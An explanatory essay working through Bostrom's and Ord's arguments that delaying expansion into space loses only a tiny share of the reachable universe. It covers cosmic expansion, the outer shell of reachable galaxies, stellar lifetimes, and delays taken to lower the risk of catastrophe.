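# Why delaying expansion into space costs only the far edge of the reachable universe

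## The claim and the ideas it rests on

A civilisation able to travel between galaxies could in principle settle billions of them. Some philosophers who study the long-term future think that such a civilisation would lose very little by starting late. During the delay, the expansion of space carries the farthest reachable galaxies permanently out of range, and the stars in the remaining galaxies use up a little more of their fuel. The civilisation can still do nearly everything else it could have done. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) estimates that waiting a year loses about one part in 5 billion of the reachable volume.

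A five-billionth of the reachable universe still contains whole galaxies, each with a vast number of stars. Losing that much to a delay seems disastrous if we count the stars, but negligible as a fraction of the whole. Most of the argument is about which of these numbers should guide a decision. The measure used below is the *share lost*, which is the value lost to a delay divided by the total value attainable without it. A *delay* is the number of years by which the first settling craft leave late, with everything else unchanged unless otherwise stated.

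### Lives lost per second

The large estimate of what is lost through delay came first, in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), an article in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. Bostrom starts from the idea that stars are giving off energy that nobody uses, and that an advanced civilisation could have used it to run worthwhile lives. Each year without settlement therefore has an opportunity cost, which he set out to estimate.

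An estimate already existed. The astronomer Milan Ćirković had reasoned from the rate at which entropy (roughly, energy's loss of usefulness) increases, and had arrived at 10^46 potential lives lost per century in our own supercluster of galaxies. Bostrom thought this too generous for a lower bound, because it assumes that a civilisation could put all of the lost entropy to work, and no known technology comes close to that. Bostrom counted stars instead:

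- The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxy groups and clusters to which the Milky Way belongs, has about 10^13 stars.
- A planet-sized computer that drew on the output of one star could perform about 10^42 operations per second.
- A human brain performs perhaps 10^17 operations per second, so one star could run about 10^25 simulated human minds, and the supercluster about 10^38.

If each of those minds lives for a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so that is about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives for each second of delay, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

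These inputs are shaky. The figure for computing power comes from an unpublished manuscript about star-sized computers, and many philosophers doubt that a simulated brain would have any experiences. Bostrom therefore repeated the calculation for biological people. At 10^10 people per star, a little more than the present population of the Earth, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people. The loss would then be over 10^13 lives per second, more than a thousand times the number of people now alive. The two population estimates differ by a factor of 10^15, but Bostrom replies that the exact numbers do not matter so long as they are huge.

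On its face, this is an overwhelming case for haste, though Bostrom rejects haste later in the same article after weighing delay against the risk of never expanding at all (see the section on pauses for safety). To a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total wellbeing they produce, a project that brought settlement forward by one second would be worth 10^29 lives, provided that those lives are good, which is far more than any ordinary charity achieves. Bostrom points out that a person who cares about friendship, noble character or beauty could reach the same conclusion by adding up the good in different lives, without discounting any of it because many others are also well off or because it comes late. Even those conditions can be relaxed somewhat.

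But 10^29 lives per second is a rate, so we can't compare it with the whole until we know how long the supercluster could support people. Galaxies last for billions of years, so one billion years is a deliberately low estimate. That is 10 million centuries, which at 10^38 lives per century gives a total of 10^45 lives. A year's delay forfeits 10^36 of them, or one in a billion. If we count only biological humans, the total is 10^30 lives and a year's delay forfeits 10^21, which is again one in a billion. The share is the same because the size of the population cancels out. Someone who is unsure whether simulated minds count can therefore be quite sure of the share lost, even though their estimate of the number of lives at stake is uncertain by fifteen orders of magnitude.

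The calculation assumes that the supercluster is full from the first day of settlement and that the billion years end on the same date however late the settlers arrive. Later cases drop each of these assumptions, which can change the answer a great deal.

Bostrom also cautiously limited himself to the Virgo Supercluster, because in a larger region it is less certain that other civilisations will not have got there first. Ord considers the whole region that a civilisation from Earth could affect, which he estimates holds between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, at least a hundred million times as many as the supercluster. He grants that the losses from delay defy comprehension in absolute terms, but adds that "for most purposes it is the relative scale that matters".

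### Two pictures of a delay

The claim is that a delay in expanding into space would lose only some galaxies at the far edge of the reachable universe and a short stretch of time, leaving nearly all of the future intact. One might instead imagine that a delay leaves every galaxy and every century slightly poorer, in which case it would do the same sort of damage as a risk of extinction.

An open-air market several kilometres long shows the difference. Each stall owner goes home unless a customer arrives in time, and at the far end one owner is already packing up every minute. A large party of shoppers that arrives at opening time can reach 1,000 stalls before they close, then trade at each for about 600 minutes. If the party arrives a minute late, it loses one of those stalls and one minute of trading at each of the others, which together make up about one part in 375 of the day's trade.

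Now suppose the shoppers are on time, but there is a one-in-ten chance that a storm keeps the market from opening. If it does, they lose every stall, near and far, for the whole time the market would have been open, so on average they lose a tenth of everything.

If the market were a thousand times longer and stayed open for a thousand times as many minutes, and the owners at the far end still left at one a minute, the late shoppers would lose one part in 375,000. The average loss from the storm would still be a tenth. A fixed loss at the edge is a smaller share of a bigger future, but a risk to the whole future takes the same share on average however big that future is. If V is the total value at stake, a risk p of losing everything means an average loss of pV, which is a share p. A delay that removes a fixed amount m loses a share m/V, which halves whenever V doubles.

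The storm stands for an *existential catastrophe*, meaning extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what a civilisation could have achieved. The risk of such a catastrophe causes a *proportional loss*, because in expectation (weighting each outcome by its probability) it takes the same fraction from every part of the future. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, a chapter in the 2025 collection *Essays on Longtermism*, Ord reaches a matching result by another route. Ord argues that the expected value of reducing existential risk grows in proportion to the whole of humanity's potential, while the value of reaching every stage of progress a year sooner does not grow with the length of the future.

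None of this proves that leaving late is more like arriving late at the market than like the storm. That depends on how the future is built, and for some futures the comfortable comparison is wrong. Identifying those futures requires a few ideas from cosmology and one from economics.

### Expanding space and the limit of reach

Distant galaxies are moving away from us, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. The standard explanation is that the space between galaxies is stretching, which carries them apart like marks on a stretched rubber band. Gravity holds planets, galaxies and clusters of galaxies together despite the stretching. It also binds the Milky Way to the 54 other members of its Local Group, but all galaxies outside the group are drifting away.

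Cosmologists track the stretching with the *scale factor*, the size of distances between unbound galaxies at a given time relative to their size today. It is 1 now. When it reaches 2, a galaxy that is now 10 billion light years away will be 20 billion light years away. Cosmologists also use *comoving distance*, the actual distance divided by the scale factor, to avoid restating every distance as space grows. The galaxy's comoving distance stays at about 10 billion light years. All distances to galaxies from here on are comoving.

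The expansion is also speeding up, which limits how far anything can go. On the most widely accepted model, the scale factor will eventually double about every 12 billion years. A flash of light that leaves the Earth today crosses one light year of the map in its first year. When the scale factor reaches 2, the light crosses only half a light year of the map in a year, because the same stretch of map then covers twice as much actual space. Once the doubling is steady, the light travels half as far across the map in each period of 12 billion years as it did in the period before. The sum of such distances (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) never passes a certain total, so the light never gets beyond a fixed point on the map, even if it travels for ever.

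For light that leaves now, the fixed point lies about 16.5 billion light years away. Ord calls the sphere with that radius the *affectable universe*, which contains everything that something leaving Earth now at light speed could ever reach. Cosmologists had long known its boundary as the event horizon, but they normally define it as the limit beyond which present events will never become visible from Earth. According to Ord, the region inside it had no official name. The observable universe today has a radius of 46.4 billion light years, and fewer than 5 percent of its galaxies lie within the affectable universe.

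The affectable universe shrinks on the map as time passes, because light that leaves later misses the years in which it could have travelled farthest on the map. The layer of galaxies that a delay puts beyond reach is the *outer shell*. This assumes the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. If it did not, there might be no limit to how far light could reach, and a delay would then put no galaxies beyond reach.

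The lifetime of stars sets another kind of limit. *A Dying Universe*, Adams and Laughlin's long review of what physics implies about the distant future, places the *stellar era* (which it calls the Stelliferous Era) between about a million years and 100 trillion years after the Big Bang. The gas that forms new stars runs short after roughly 1 to 10 trillion years. The smallest stars, which have less than a tenth of the Sun's mass and burn their fuel very slowly, last for more than 10 trillion years. The universe is now 13.8 billion years old, so only about 0.01% of the era has passed. The review was written before astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, but that discovery hardly affects these dates, since a star's life depends mainly on its mass and its fuel.

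### Adding up value over time

The remaining idea is a way to express the value of a whole future as one number. Ord's chapter plots *value per year*, the amount of good realised in each year, against time. The total value of the future is the area under the curve, or equivalently the average value per year multiplied by the number of years. For a classical utilitarian, value per year is that year's happiness minus its suffering. Other people may want to count knowledge, art or equality, and the curve can include those too.

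Ord's graph can represent value only if value can be at least roughly added up and each piece of it has a date. Many theories meet these conditions, including the view that more good lives are always better and some views that give less weight to each extra person alive at the same time. A theory that ranks futures by the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live does not, because each year's contribution to that average depends on what happens in other years. The graph also does not cover parts of morality that do not concern value, such as rules that nobody may break.

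Ord's conclusion depends on applying no discount to later years. Economists often count a benefit for less the later it comes. With a discount of one percent a year, postponing the entire future by one year would make every part of it count for about one percent less, so the delay would lose about one percent of the future's total value. Ord replies that this kind of impatience has little support when the benefits go to other people. In experiments, people are roughly indifferent to when future generations receive a benefit, and most moral philosophers think a person's date of birth should not affect how much they matter.

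On the graph, a delay shifts the future part of the curve to the right. How much is lost depends largely on whether the end shifts too. With a *fixed end date*, civilisation or its resources run out at a set calendar time, regardless of when expansion began, and any part of the curve pushed past that date is lost. With a *moving end date*, the end comes a set time after some stage of development, so a late start also postpones the end.

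Each of the following sections takes one possible future and gives the share lost to a delay of one year, a thousand years and a million years. Only the one-year delay resembles anything a present-day decision might cause. The million-year delay is more than three times the 300,000 years our species has existed, and is included to show how long a delay can be before the loss becomes large.

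## An empty universe with accelerating expansion

In the simplest case, no other civilisation competes for the galaxies, settlers travel at close to the speed of light, and the density of dark energy never changes. Dark energy is the unknown form of energy that makes the expansion of space speed up. Ord makes these assumptions through most of *The Edges of Our Universe* to find upper limits on what a civilisation could do. If we also assume that every galaxy the settlers reach is worth the same, the share of value lost to a delay equals the share of galaxies that drop out of reach, which we can calculate with little more than the formula for the volume of a sphere.

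### The outer shell

Ord calculates that light released at the Big Bang could eventually cross 62.9 billion light years of comoving distance. It would have covered 46.4 billion by now, which leaves 16.5 billion, the radius of the affectable universe.

A craft that leaves next year instead of now loses the light year it would have covered in that time, so the farthest point it can reach is one light year closer to home. In general, the reachable radius shrinks by 1/a light years per year, where a is the scale factor.

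Taking one light year off 16.5 billion sounds like a loss of one part in 16.5 billion. The actual loss is three times as large, because galaxies fill a volume. Imagine a wooden cube that measures 100 centimetres along each side. If a carpenter trims it to 99 centimetres, its volume falls from 1,000,000 to 970,299 cubic centimetres, a loss of just under 3%. One percent has gone from the length, one from the width and one from the height. A sphere behaves in the same way, since its volume also depends on the cube of its size. If the radius R shrinks by d, the share lost is

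1 − (1 − d/R)³ = 3d/R − 3(d/R)² + (d/R)³

When d is tiny compared with R, only the term 3d/R matters. For a one-year delay, this is 3 divided by 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives it as about one in 5 billion.

Ord converts the share into a number of galaxies using an astronomical estimate of 0.0009 galaxies per cube of space a million light years on a side. This gives about 17.5 billion galaxies in the affectable universe, which he rounds up to 20 billion because the count is uncertain. A shell one light year thick at the edge has the volume of about 3,400 such cubes, so it contains about three galaxies. Losing three galaxies over a year amounts to losing thousands of stars every second. Astronomers may still find many small, faint galaxies that earlier surveys missed. If the true number were ten times higher, a year's delay would lose thirty galaxies instead of three, but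 the share lost would be the same.

The loss falls only at the edge because the late craft follows the same path across the map as a punctual one, always one light year behind. Both craft can reach a galaxy 5 billion light years away, or one 16 billion light years away, though the late craft arrives after the galaxy's stars have burned a little more fuel, a loss calculated in the next section. Only galaxies in the last light year of the map are within range of the punctual craft but not the late one.

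A craft that left on time would need about 400 billion years to get to the galaxies that a one-year delay puts out of reach. The distance it can still cover starts at 16.5 billion light years and halves about every 12 billion years, so it must halve 34 times to fall to one light year.

When a galaxy passes out of reach, nothing visible changes in the sky. Astronomers on Earth can go on receiving its light, ever fainter and redder, but they will never see anything that happens there after that moment. A galaxy can recede faster than light and still be within reach, contrary to a common assumption. Galaxies beyond about 14.4 billion light years already recede this fast, and about a third of the galaxies we could still reach are among them. A craft can catch these because the space behind it is expanding too, which adds to its distance from the Earth.

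### Longer delays

For delays that are short by cosmic standards, the loss is proportional to the delay. A civilisation that waits a thousand years loses about one in 5 million of the reachable galaxies, or some 3,000 of them. If it waits a million years, it loses one in 5,000, or about 3 million. Ord finds that it could wait about 50 million years before losing 1%. His table begins at a million years, and the first two rows below extend it to shorter delays.

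| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1 in 5 billion |
| 1,000 years | about 1 in 5 million |
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

The share of the reachable universe lost to a delay is roughly the delay divided by 5.5 billion years, the figure from the shell calculation. A million years is a tiny fraction of that, but a billion years is almost a fifth, so the loss stops being small at around a billion years. Ord's figure of 20% for a billion-year delay is rough; the cube formula gives about 17%.

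Beyond that, the share lost grows more slowly, since at the same pace a delay of 5.5 billion years would leave nothing. The reachable radius halves about every 12 billion years. Halving a sphere's radius leaves an eighth of its volume, so the reachable volume halves about every 4 billion years. A civilisation that waits 4 billion years can reach about half of what it could have reached, and one that waits 8 billion years about a quarter.

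Each further year of delay removes roughly the same share of whatever is still within reach, between one part in 5 billion and one in 6 billion, whether the year comes now or 50 billion years from now. The radius shrinks by less each year, but there is also less of it left. Waiting one more year therefore never suddenly becomes a large loss, and a civilisation that decides one year at a time could keep postponing its departure, losing very little each time, until nearly everything was out of reach.

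The picture of a smoothly shrinking sphere is no longer accurate at the end. In about 150 billion years the reachable radius will be some 6 million light years, measured in today's distances, which is too short to include the nearest group of galaxies outside our own. Ord's calculation of this date falls between those of earlier simulations, which gave 100 billion and 175 billion years. A civilisation that waited that long would still have the Local Group's 55 galaxies, or what remained of them after mergers, out of the 20 billion reachable today.

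### Slower craft

Nobody knows how fast a craft could travel between galaxies, so it would be awkward if the small share depended on near-light speed. It hardly does. Suppose that settlers travel at a constant fraction f of the speed of light. At any time they have gone f times as far across the map as light would have, so their radius is f × 16.5 billion light years. A year's delay takes f light years off it, and the share lost is

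3f / (f × 16.5 billion) = 3 / 16.5 billion

The speed cancels out. What does change is the size of the region, which depends on the cube of the speed. Starting from Ord's round figures of 20 billion galaxies and a loss of three a year, we get:

| Speed as a share of light speed | Reachable radius in light years | Reachable galaxies | Average time to lose one galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 billion | 20 billion | 4 months |
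| 50% | 8.25 billion | 2.5 billion | 3 years |
| 10% | 1.65 billion | 20 million | 300 years |
| 2% | 330 million | 160,000 | 40,000 years |

At a tenth of light speed, settlers could reach only a thousandth as many galaxies as at light speed, and each year of delay would put a thousandth as many out of reach.

Speed matters far more than an early start because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed. Ord remarks that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made the craft even one part in 5 billion faster. A third of that improvement would be enough, since a small percentage gain in speed adds about three times that percentage to the volume. Craft travelling at 51% of light speed could reach about 6% more galaxies than craft travelling at 50% if both left together, so the faster craft could leave more than 300 million years later and still reach as many. The same kind of comparison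 applies to a delay that makes the venture safer, which a later section covers.

The expansion of space slows a coasting craft relative to the galaxies it passes, which can cut the distance it covers by as much as half over a long enough journey. Settlers could avoid most of this loss by running their engines throughout, or by stopping at many galaxies on the way and accelerating again from each. Ord expects the second method to give an average speed close to the top speed. Galaxies typically lie millions of light years apart, so a craft would spend far longer coasting between them than speeding up, slowing down and preparing for its next trip.

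He estimates that the result holds only above about 2% of light speed, because matter is spread unevenly. The shell calculation treats galaxies as evenly scattered, which is reasonable only over distances of about 300 million light years or more. A sphere of that radius is about the size of Laniakea, the supercluster we live in, and some of the empty regions between superclusters are larger. Craft moving at 2% of light speed could get just beyond this distance. For slower craft, the share lost would depend on whether the edge of the region ran through a crowded patch or an empty one. At 10% of light speed, the region would hold more than a hundred superclusters, and local differences would largely average out.

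A craft needs about 0.2% of light speed to escape the Milky Way from our position. A civilisation that could not reach this speed might have to stay in its home galaxy, in which case it would lose no other galaxies by delaying. It could get round the limit, for example by moving outwards in stages to places where escape is easier.

Speed also affects the date in the last row of the delay table. At 2% of light speed, the Local Group would be cut off after about 80 billion years instead of 150 billion. This makes little difference to the argument, because 80 billion years is still much longer than any delay worth considering.

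### Losing galaxies in clumps

The loss of three galaxies a year is an average. Most galaxies belong to groups or clusters held together by gravity, so a craft that reaches one member can go on to the others. When the edge passes a group, all its galaxies drop out of reach together. The Virgo cluster, the nearest large cluster to us, has around 1,000 galaxies.

The actual losses would be very uneven from year to year. If galaxies were lost only in clusters of 1,000, one cluster would be lost about every 330 years, and none in the years between. A one-year delay would then have about a 1 in 330 chance of losing 1,000 galaxies. Real groups vary in size, and most are much smaller than the Virgo cluster, so the gaps between losses would be shorter.

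In principle, a civilisation could save a cluster of galaxies by leaving just before the cluster passes out of reach. It would need to know the position of the edge to within a light year or so, over a distance of 16.5 billion light years, whereas cosmologists know the quantities that fix the edge to about 1%. Without far better measurements, the expected loss from waiting another year is still three galaxies. The clumping of galaxies matters less over longer delays. A delay of a million years loses about 3 million galaxies, enough for the large and small groups to average out.

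### A check from the age of the universe

A much cruder argument gives nearly the same answer without any geometry. In a blog post that shares the title of Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, Paul Christiano (2013) looked for an upper bound on how fast the universe loses usable value. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Bostrom's idea, he reasoned that the universe has existed for roughly 10 billion years, so we should not expect cosmic processes to destroy much more than one part in 10 billion of its value per year.

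Suppose some process destroyed a millionth of the remaining value every year. About 37% would be left after a million years, about 0.005% after 10 million years, and practically nothing after 10 billion years. The universe is older than that and still full of burning stars, so either no such process exists or it started very recently. Without some special reason, it would be a strange coincidence for us to be alive just as it began.

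Ord's figure of one part in 5 billion is about twice Christiano's estimate, which is close agreement for two such different methods. Christiano's method is also broader, because it applies to the burning of stars and to processes nobody has thought of, as well as to the loss of distant galaxies.

The rule also holds for when the universe was a billion years old, when it would have allowed a loss of about one part in a billion per year. Ord gives a scale factor of 0.15 and a reachable radius of 43.6 billion light years for that time. The radius was shrinking by almost 7 light years a year, which works out to an annual loss of one part in 2 billion, well within the limit.

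But the rule will become less accurate with time, because once accelerating expansion dominates, the share of reachable galaxies lost each year stays the same however old the universe becomes. When the universe is 100 billion years old, the rule would imply a loss of no more than about one part in 100 billion a year, but the true figure would still be between one in 5 billion and one in 6 billion.

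The argument has a gap even today. If a sudden process could wipe out everything at once, nobody would observe a universe where it had already happened, so we can infer little from our survival about how likely such a process is. The rule also leaves out dangers that a civilisation creates for itself. It is best treated as evidence that we haven't overlooked a slow, steady cosmic loss, and a factor of two hardly matters for that purpose.

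### If dark energy changes

Ord's figures would stay roughly right if dark energy varied a little while the expansion went on accelerating. They would no longer hold if the acceleration ended permanently, and if dark energy grew denser, it could tear everything apart within a finite time. Recent data do not settle whether dark energy is changing. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) uses galaxy maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument in Arizona, and reports no significant sign of change from the maps alone. Combined with measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow, the maps conflict with constant dark energy at 2.8 sigma, well short of the five that physicists usually require for a discovery. *Universal distance modes from DESI BAO and Type Ia supernovae* (2026) attributes the apparent change to a mismatch in estimates of the density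 of matter, and *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (2026) shows that results also depend on which catalogue of exploding stars researchers include. The European space telescope Euclid should provide a further test in mid-2027, when its first dark energy results are due (Leroy and Escoffier, *Télescope spatial Euclid*, 2026).

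## Stars that burn for a limited time

After a million-year delay, settlers can still reach more than 99.9% of the galaxies that were reachable before it, but they arrive late at every one, and some starlight is wasted in the meantime. How much this matters depends on how late they arrive and how long the stars keep burning.

### When the last stars go out

A galaxy stops making ordinary stars when it runs out of cold gas. Adams and Laughlin estimate that a typical disc galaxy has enough for another 5 to 15 billion years at today's rate of star formation. If the rate falls in proportion to the remaining gas, the supply lasts about 23 times as long, or 120 to 350 billion years. Dying stars return some of their gas, which makes the supply last three or four times longer, and gas drifting in from outside could at most double it. Star formation may also slow faster than the gas runs out. Allowing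 for these effects, Adams and Laughlin expect star formation to end between 1 and 100 trillion years from now.

More recent estimates put the end of star formation much sooner. Loeb, Batista and Sloan (2016), in *Relative Likelihood for Life as a Function of Cosmic Time*, extended the measured decline in star formation into the future and found that the rate drops below a hundred-thousandth of its present level within 56 billion years. Kipping (2025), in *Solar Hegemony*, simulated a million stars whose formation dates follow the same decline, and the last of them formed about 60 billion years after the Big Bang. Both results depend on a curve fitted to past star formation, which may not predict future rates well. For their main calculation, Loeb and colleagues used a slower decline based on how much gas galaxies have left.

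Models give different estimates of how many stars are still to form. *The impact of dark energy on galaxy formation* (2017) reports simulations in which most of the stars that will ever exist have already formed. *Extended Hernquist-Springel formalism for cosmic star formation* (2021) compares its own model, in which roughly half have formed, with a simulation in which about 88% have.

If star formation ends within a few hundred billion years, the lifetime of the smallest stars determines when the last stars go out. These are red dwarfs, which have less than about a quarter of the Sun's mass. They burn their fuel slowly and can use nearly all of it. The Sun will burn only about 10% of its hydrogen during its main lifetime, because the rest never reaches the core. *Red Dwarfs and the End of the Main Sequence* (Adams, Laughlin and Graves, 2004) describes a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass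 whose gas keeps churning between centre and surface for 5.74 trillion years, carrying almost all of its hydrogen into the core. The star therefore has about as much usable fuel as the Sun, but burns it over trillions of years.

By their figures, a red dwarf with a quarter of the Sun's mass burns for about a trillion years, and the smallest burn for 12 trillion. *The End of the Main Sequence* (Laughlin, Bodenheimer and Adams, 1997), an earlier paper from the same group, put the lifetime of the smallest at about 10 trillion years. In Kipping's simulation, no stars remain after 10.7 trillion years.

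The calculations below use 10 trillion years as the length of the stellar era. The 100 trillion years mentioned earlier is an outer limit. Using it would make the loss from late arrival ten times smaller.

### Counting star-years

A star-year is one star burning for one year. Adams and colleagues used this unit to calculate what share of all stellar history they and their co-workers had modelled. Suppose for now that every star-year is worth the same if somebody is there to use the light, and nothing otherwise. Red dwarfs between 8% and 25% of the Sun's mass provide about 90% of all star-years, so nearly all star-years are in the distant future.

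If settlers reach a galaxy six years late, they lose six years of output from every star already burning there, but nothing from stars that form after they arrive. It is less obvious which six years of their own history they lose.

If a tenant has a flat from 1 January to 31 December but moves in on 8 January, the calendar week they lose is the first week of January. Counted from the day they move in, though, they still have a first week, a second and a third, and the week they lose is the last one, because the lease ends before they reach it.

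In the same way, settlers who arrive six years late still build their first towns and go through whatever stages follow. Each stage comes six years later, and they lose the last six years of their history because the stars have gone out by then. The unused light at the beginning and the missing years at the end are the same loss, so subtracting both would count it twice.

Ord's chapter on humanity's trajectory shows that, in general, a delay with a fixed end date adds a period at the starting level of value and removes an equally long period at the final level. An unsettled galaxy starts at zero, so the added period has no value and the loss is exactly the value of the final period. If every year is equally valuable, the share lost is the length of the delay divided by the length of the stellar era. A later section covers cases where the final years are worth more or less than the others.

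### Why a year's delay grows on the way

Settlers who leave a year late arrive more than a year late, and the extra delay grows with the distance they travel.

The late craft stays one light year behind on the map, but when the scale factor reaches 6, that gap is six light years of actual space, which the craft takes six years to cross. A craft moving at half the speed of light trails by half a light year on the map. That gap becomes three light years of actual space, which also takes six years to cross at that speed. In general, the delay at arrival is the delay at departure multiplied by the scale factor at arrival.

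Light behaves the same way. If someone on Earth sent two flashes a year apart, a distant observer who received them when the scale factor was 6 would see them six years apart. Ord uses the same ratio to explain why events in distant galaxies look slowed down to us.

Ord also calculates how long it takes to reach the affectable galaxies. At light speed, settlers could get to half of them within 30 billion years, 90% within 60 billion and 99% within 100 billion. The same times hold at any constant fraction of light speed for the smaller region that such craft can reach. Ord's formula for the expansion of space gives the scale factor at each of these times, and so the lateness:

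| Travel time | Share of reachable galaxies reached | Scale factor on arrival | Lateness after a 1-year delay | Lateness after a million-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion years | 50% | 6 | 6 years | 6 million years |
| 60 billion years | 90% | 34 | 34 years | 34 million years |
| 100 billion years | 99% | 345 | 345 years | 345 million years |

The figure of 30 billion years is rounded up from the formula's halfway point of about 27 billion years, when the scale factor is 5.1. Six years is therefore slightly too high for the galaxy in the middle of the range, but it is close enough for what follows.

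Settlers who arrive six years late lose six of some 10 trillion years of starlight. Even at a galaxy that takes 100 billion years to reach, settlers who leave a year late lose only 345 years, or about one part in 30 billion.

### A million-year delay worked through

In a typical galaxy well inside the edge of the reachable universe, a million-year delay means settlers arrive 6 million years later. If every star there lasted the full 10 trillion years, they would lose 0.6 millionths of the galaxy's star-years.

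Most stars burn out sooner than that, so more stars are burning in the early years than in the late ones. The average star lasts about 2.3 trillion years, based on the stellar lifetimes that Loeb and colleagues use and a standard estimate of how common each size of star is. Counted star by star, the loss in a typical galaxy is then between two and three parts in a million.

The loss from the outer shell is 180 galaxies per million, about 300 times the first estimate for a typical galaxy and about 70 times the second.

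There is no sharp line between the two kinds of loss, so they can't simply be added together. Towards the edge, the scale factor grows greatly while the late craft is still catching up, so the settlers arrive even later than simple multiplication would suggest. The table below shows how late they are at galaxies just inside the new limit of their reach.

| Distance inside the new limit | Lateness after a million-year delay |
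|---|---|
| 1 million light years | 12 billion years |
| 1,000 light years | 120 billion years |
| 1 light year | 240 billion years |
| None | They never arrive |

Losing a galaxy altogether is thus the extreme case of arriving late. To avoid counting any loss twice, we can count the galaxies missing in each year. In any given year, the late civilisation's territory extends a million light years less far on the map than the punctual one's. The layer between the two boundaries contains every galaxy that the late civilisation would have reached by then without the delay, including those it will reach later and those it never will.

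After about 100 billion years, both civilisations have spread nearly as far as they ever will. For the remaining 99% or so of the stellar era, the missing layer holds 1.8 in 10,000 of the galaxies. Before then, the territory is smaller and the layer is a larger share of it, but those years contribute so little to the total that including them changes the answer by less than a tenth of one percent. The share of all star-years lost is therefore still 1.8 in 10,000, the same as the share of galaxies lost in the previous section. This figure already includes the losses from late arrivals.

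We can check this by counting the galaxy-years lost. If each of the roughly 3 million galaxies in the shell would have been useful for 10 trillion years, the loss there is 3 × 10^19 galaxy-years. Settlers reach the other 17.5 billion or so galaxies about 30 million years late on average. That average is well above 6 million years because they reach a few galaxies near the edge billions of years late. The total loss from these delays is about 5 × 10^17 galaxy-years, under 2% of the loss in the shell.

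A craft that left on time would have taken about 170 billion years or more to reach the galaxies in the shell, so those galaxies would never have been useful for the full 10 trillion years. Counting the full era as lost therefore overstates the loss there by about 2%, which roughly cancels the 2% loss from late arrivals everywhere else.

For the three standard delays, the results are:

| Delay | Share lost in a typical interior galaxy | Share lost overall |
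|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6 in 10 trillion | 1 in 5.5 billion |
| 1,000 years | 6 in 10 billion | 1 in 5.5 million |
| 1 million years | 6 in 10 million | 1 in 5,500 |

The figures in the middle column are calculated as if every star lasted the full 10 trillion years. Using each star's own lifetime would make them about four times as large but would hardly change the last column.

### Whether every star-year is worth the same

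The count so far gives a year of any star's life equal weight, though the smallest red dwarfs start out about a ten-thousandth as bright as the Sun. If energy is what matters, the early years should count for more, because bright stars are still burning then. Adams and Laughlin estimate that a typical galaxy today is 34 billion times as bright as the Sun, and expect ours to be about 10 billion times as bright as the Sun a trillion years from now. If a galaxy faded steadily between those two levels and then to nothing over another 7 trillion years, settlers who arrived 6 million years late would lose about 3.5 parts in a million of its remaining light.

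That figure may be too high. Adams and colleagues later calculated that the Milky Way's brightness stays roughly constant for 800 billion years before its long decline, because red dwarfs brighten as they age and nearly make up for the larger stars that have died. A red dwarf with 16% of the Sun's mass eventually spends almost 5 billion years at a third of the Sun's brightness. Their result would put the loss at about 1.4 parts in a million. Both figures are small compared with the 180 parts in a million for the shell.

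A more serious doubt is whether red dwarfs are suitable places to live. Kipping points out that most stars are small and most of the stellar era is still to come, yet we live around a fairly large star very early in that era. If all stars were equally likely to produce observers, this would be a remarkable coincidence. Kipping's statistical model favours other explanations over luck by a factor of about 1,600, and its most cautious version implies that stars below about a third of the Sun's mass produce no observers.

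This is a lot to infer from one inhabited planet. It also concerns where observers evolve, whereas settlers might build their own habitats and need only a star's light. If they did need stars above that limit, they could use the longest-lived of these, which burn for about 330 billion years. Arriving 6 million years late would then lose them about 18 parts in a million of such a star's life. They would lose a greater share with larger stars, which die sooner. The loss from late arrival would be much greater than in the main case, but for the longest-lived stars it would still be only a tenth of the loss in the shell.

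### Energy that stars never release

Ord's more general reason for not worrying about wasted starlight is that stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light, so a civilisation that could use their matter differently might have far more energy available. Matter that spirals into a black hole through a disc of hot gas gives off 5.7% of its mass as light. If a civilisation could exploit this, or something comparable, the starlight it missed before arriving would be insignificant.

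Ord's figure of 0.1% seems too low for red dwarfs. Turning hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7% of the hydrogen's mass as energy. A red dwarf that is roughly 70% hydrogen and burns nearly all of it gives off about 0.5% of its mass. A star like the Sun, which burns only a tenth of its hydrogen, gives off about 0.05%. Red dwarfs provide most of the star-years, so the higher figure is more relevant. It is less than a tenth of what a black hole could release, so Ord's argument still holds. A burned-out star also keeps more than 99% of its mass, which late settlers could still use.

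Nobody knows how to build such a power source, and Ord acknowledges the engineering obstacles. If it is possible, a galaxy is more like a fixed stock of fuel than a stream that runs to waste until someone arrives. Ord's chapter allows for both views of what a new location contributes. On the stock view, settlers who arrive late find almost everything still there and could perhaps store it for future use, an option that a later section considers. On either view, the galaxies in the outer shell are lost completely, because late settlers can never reach them.

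## A pause taken to lower the risk of catastrophe

A civilisation might have a good reason to delay expanding into space, such as making a dangerous technology safe before anybody uses it. It would still lose about one in 5.5 billion of the reachable galaxies for each year it waited, but the pause would make it more likely to have a long future at all.

### How much delay a gain in safety would pay for

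In the same 2003 article where he counted the lives lost per second, Bostrom estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. His only support was that galaxies last billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is 10 million years, so his figure fits a future that lasts at least a billion years and ends on a fixed date.

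According to Ord, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of surviving until launch by one part in 5 billion. As with the speed of the craft, an equal improvement in the quality of what the civilisation achieves in each galaxy would also justify the wait. At that rate, a one percent gain would justify waiting about 50 million years.

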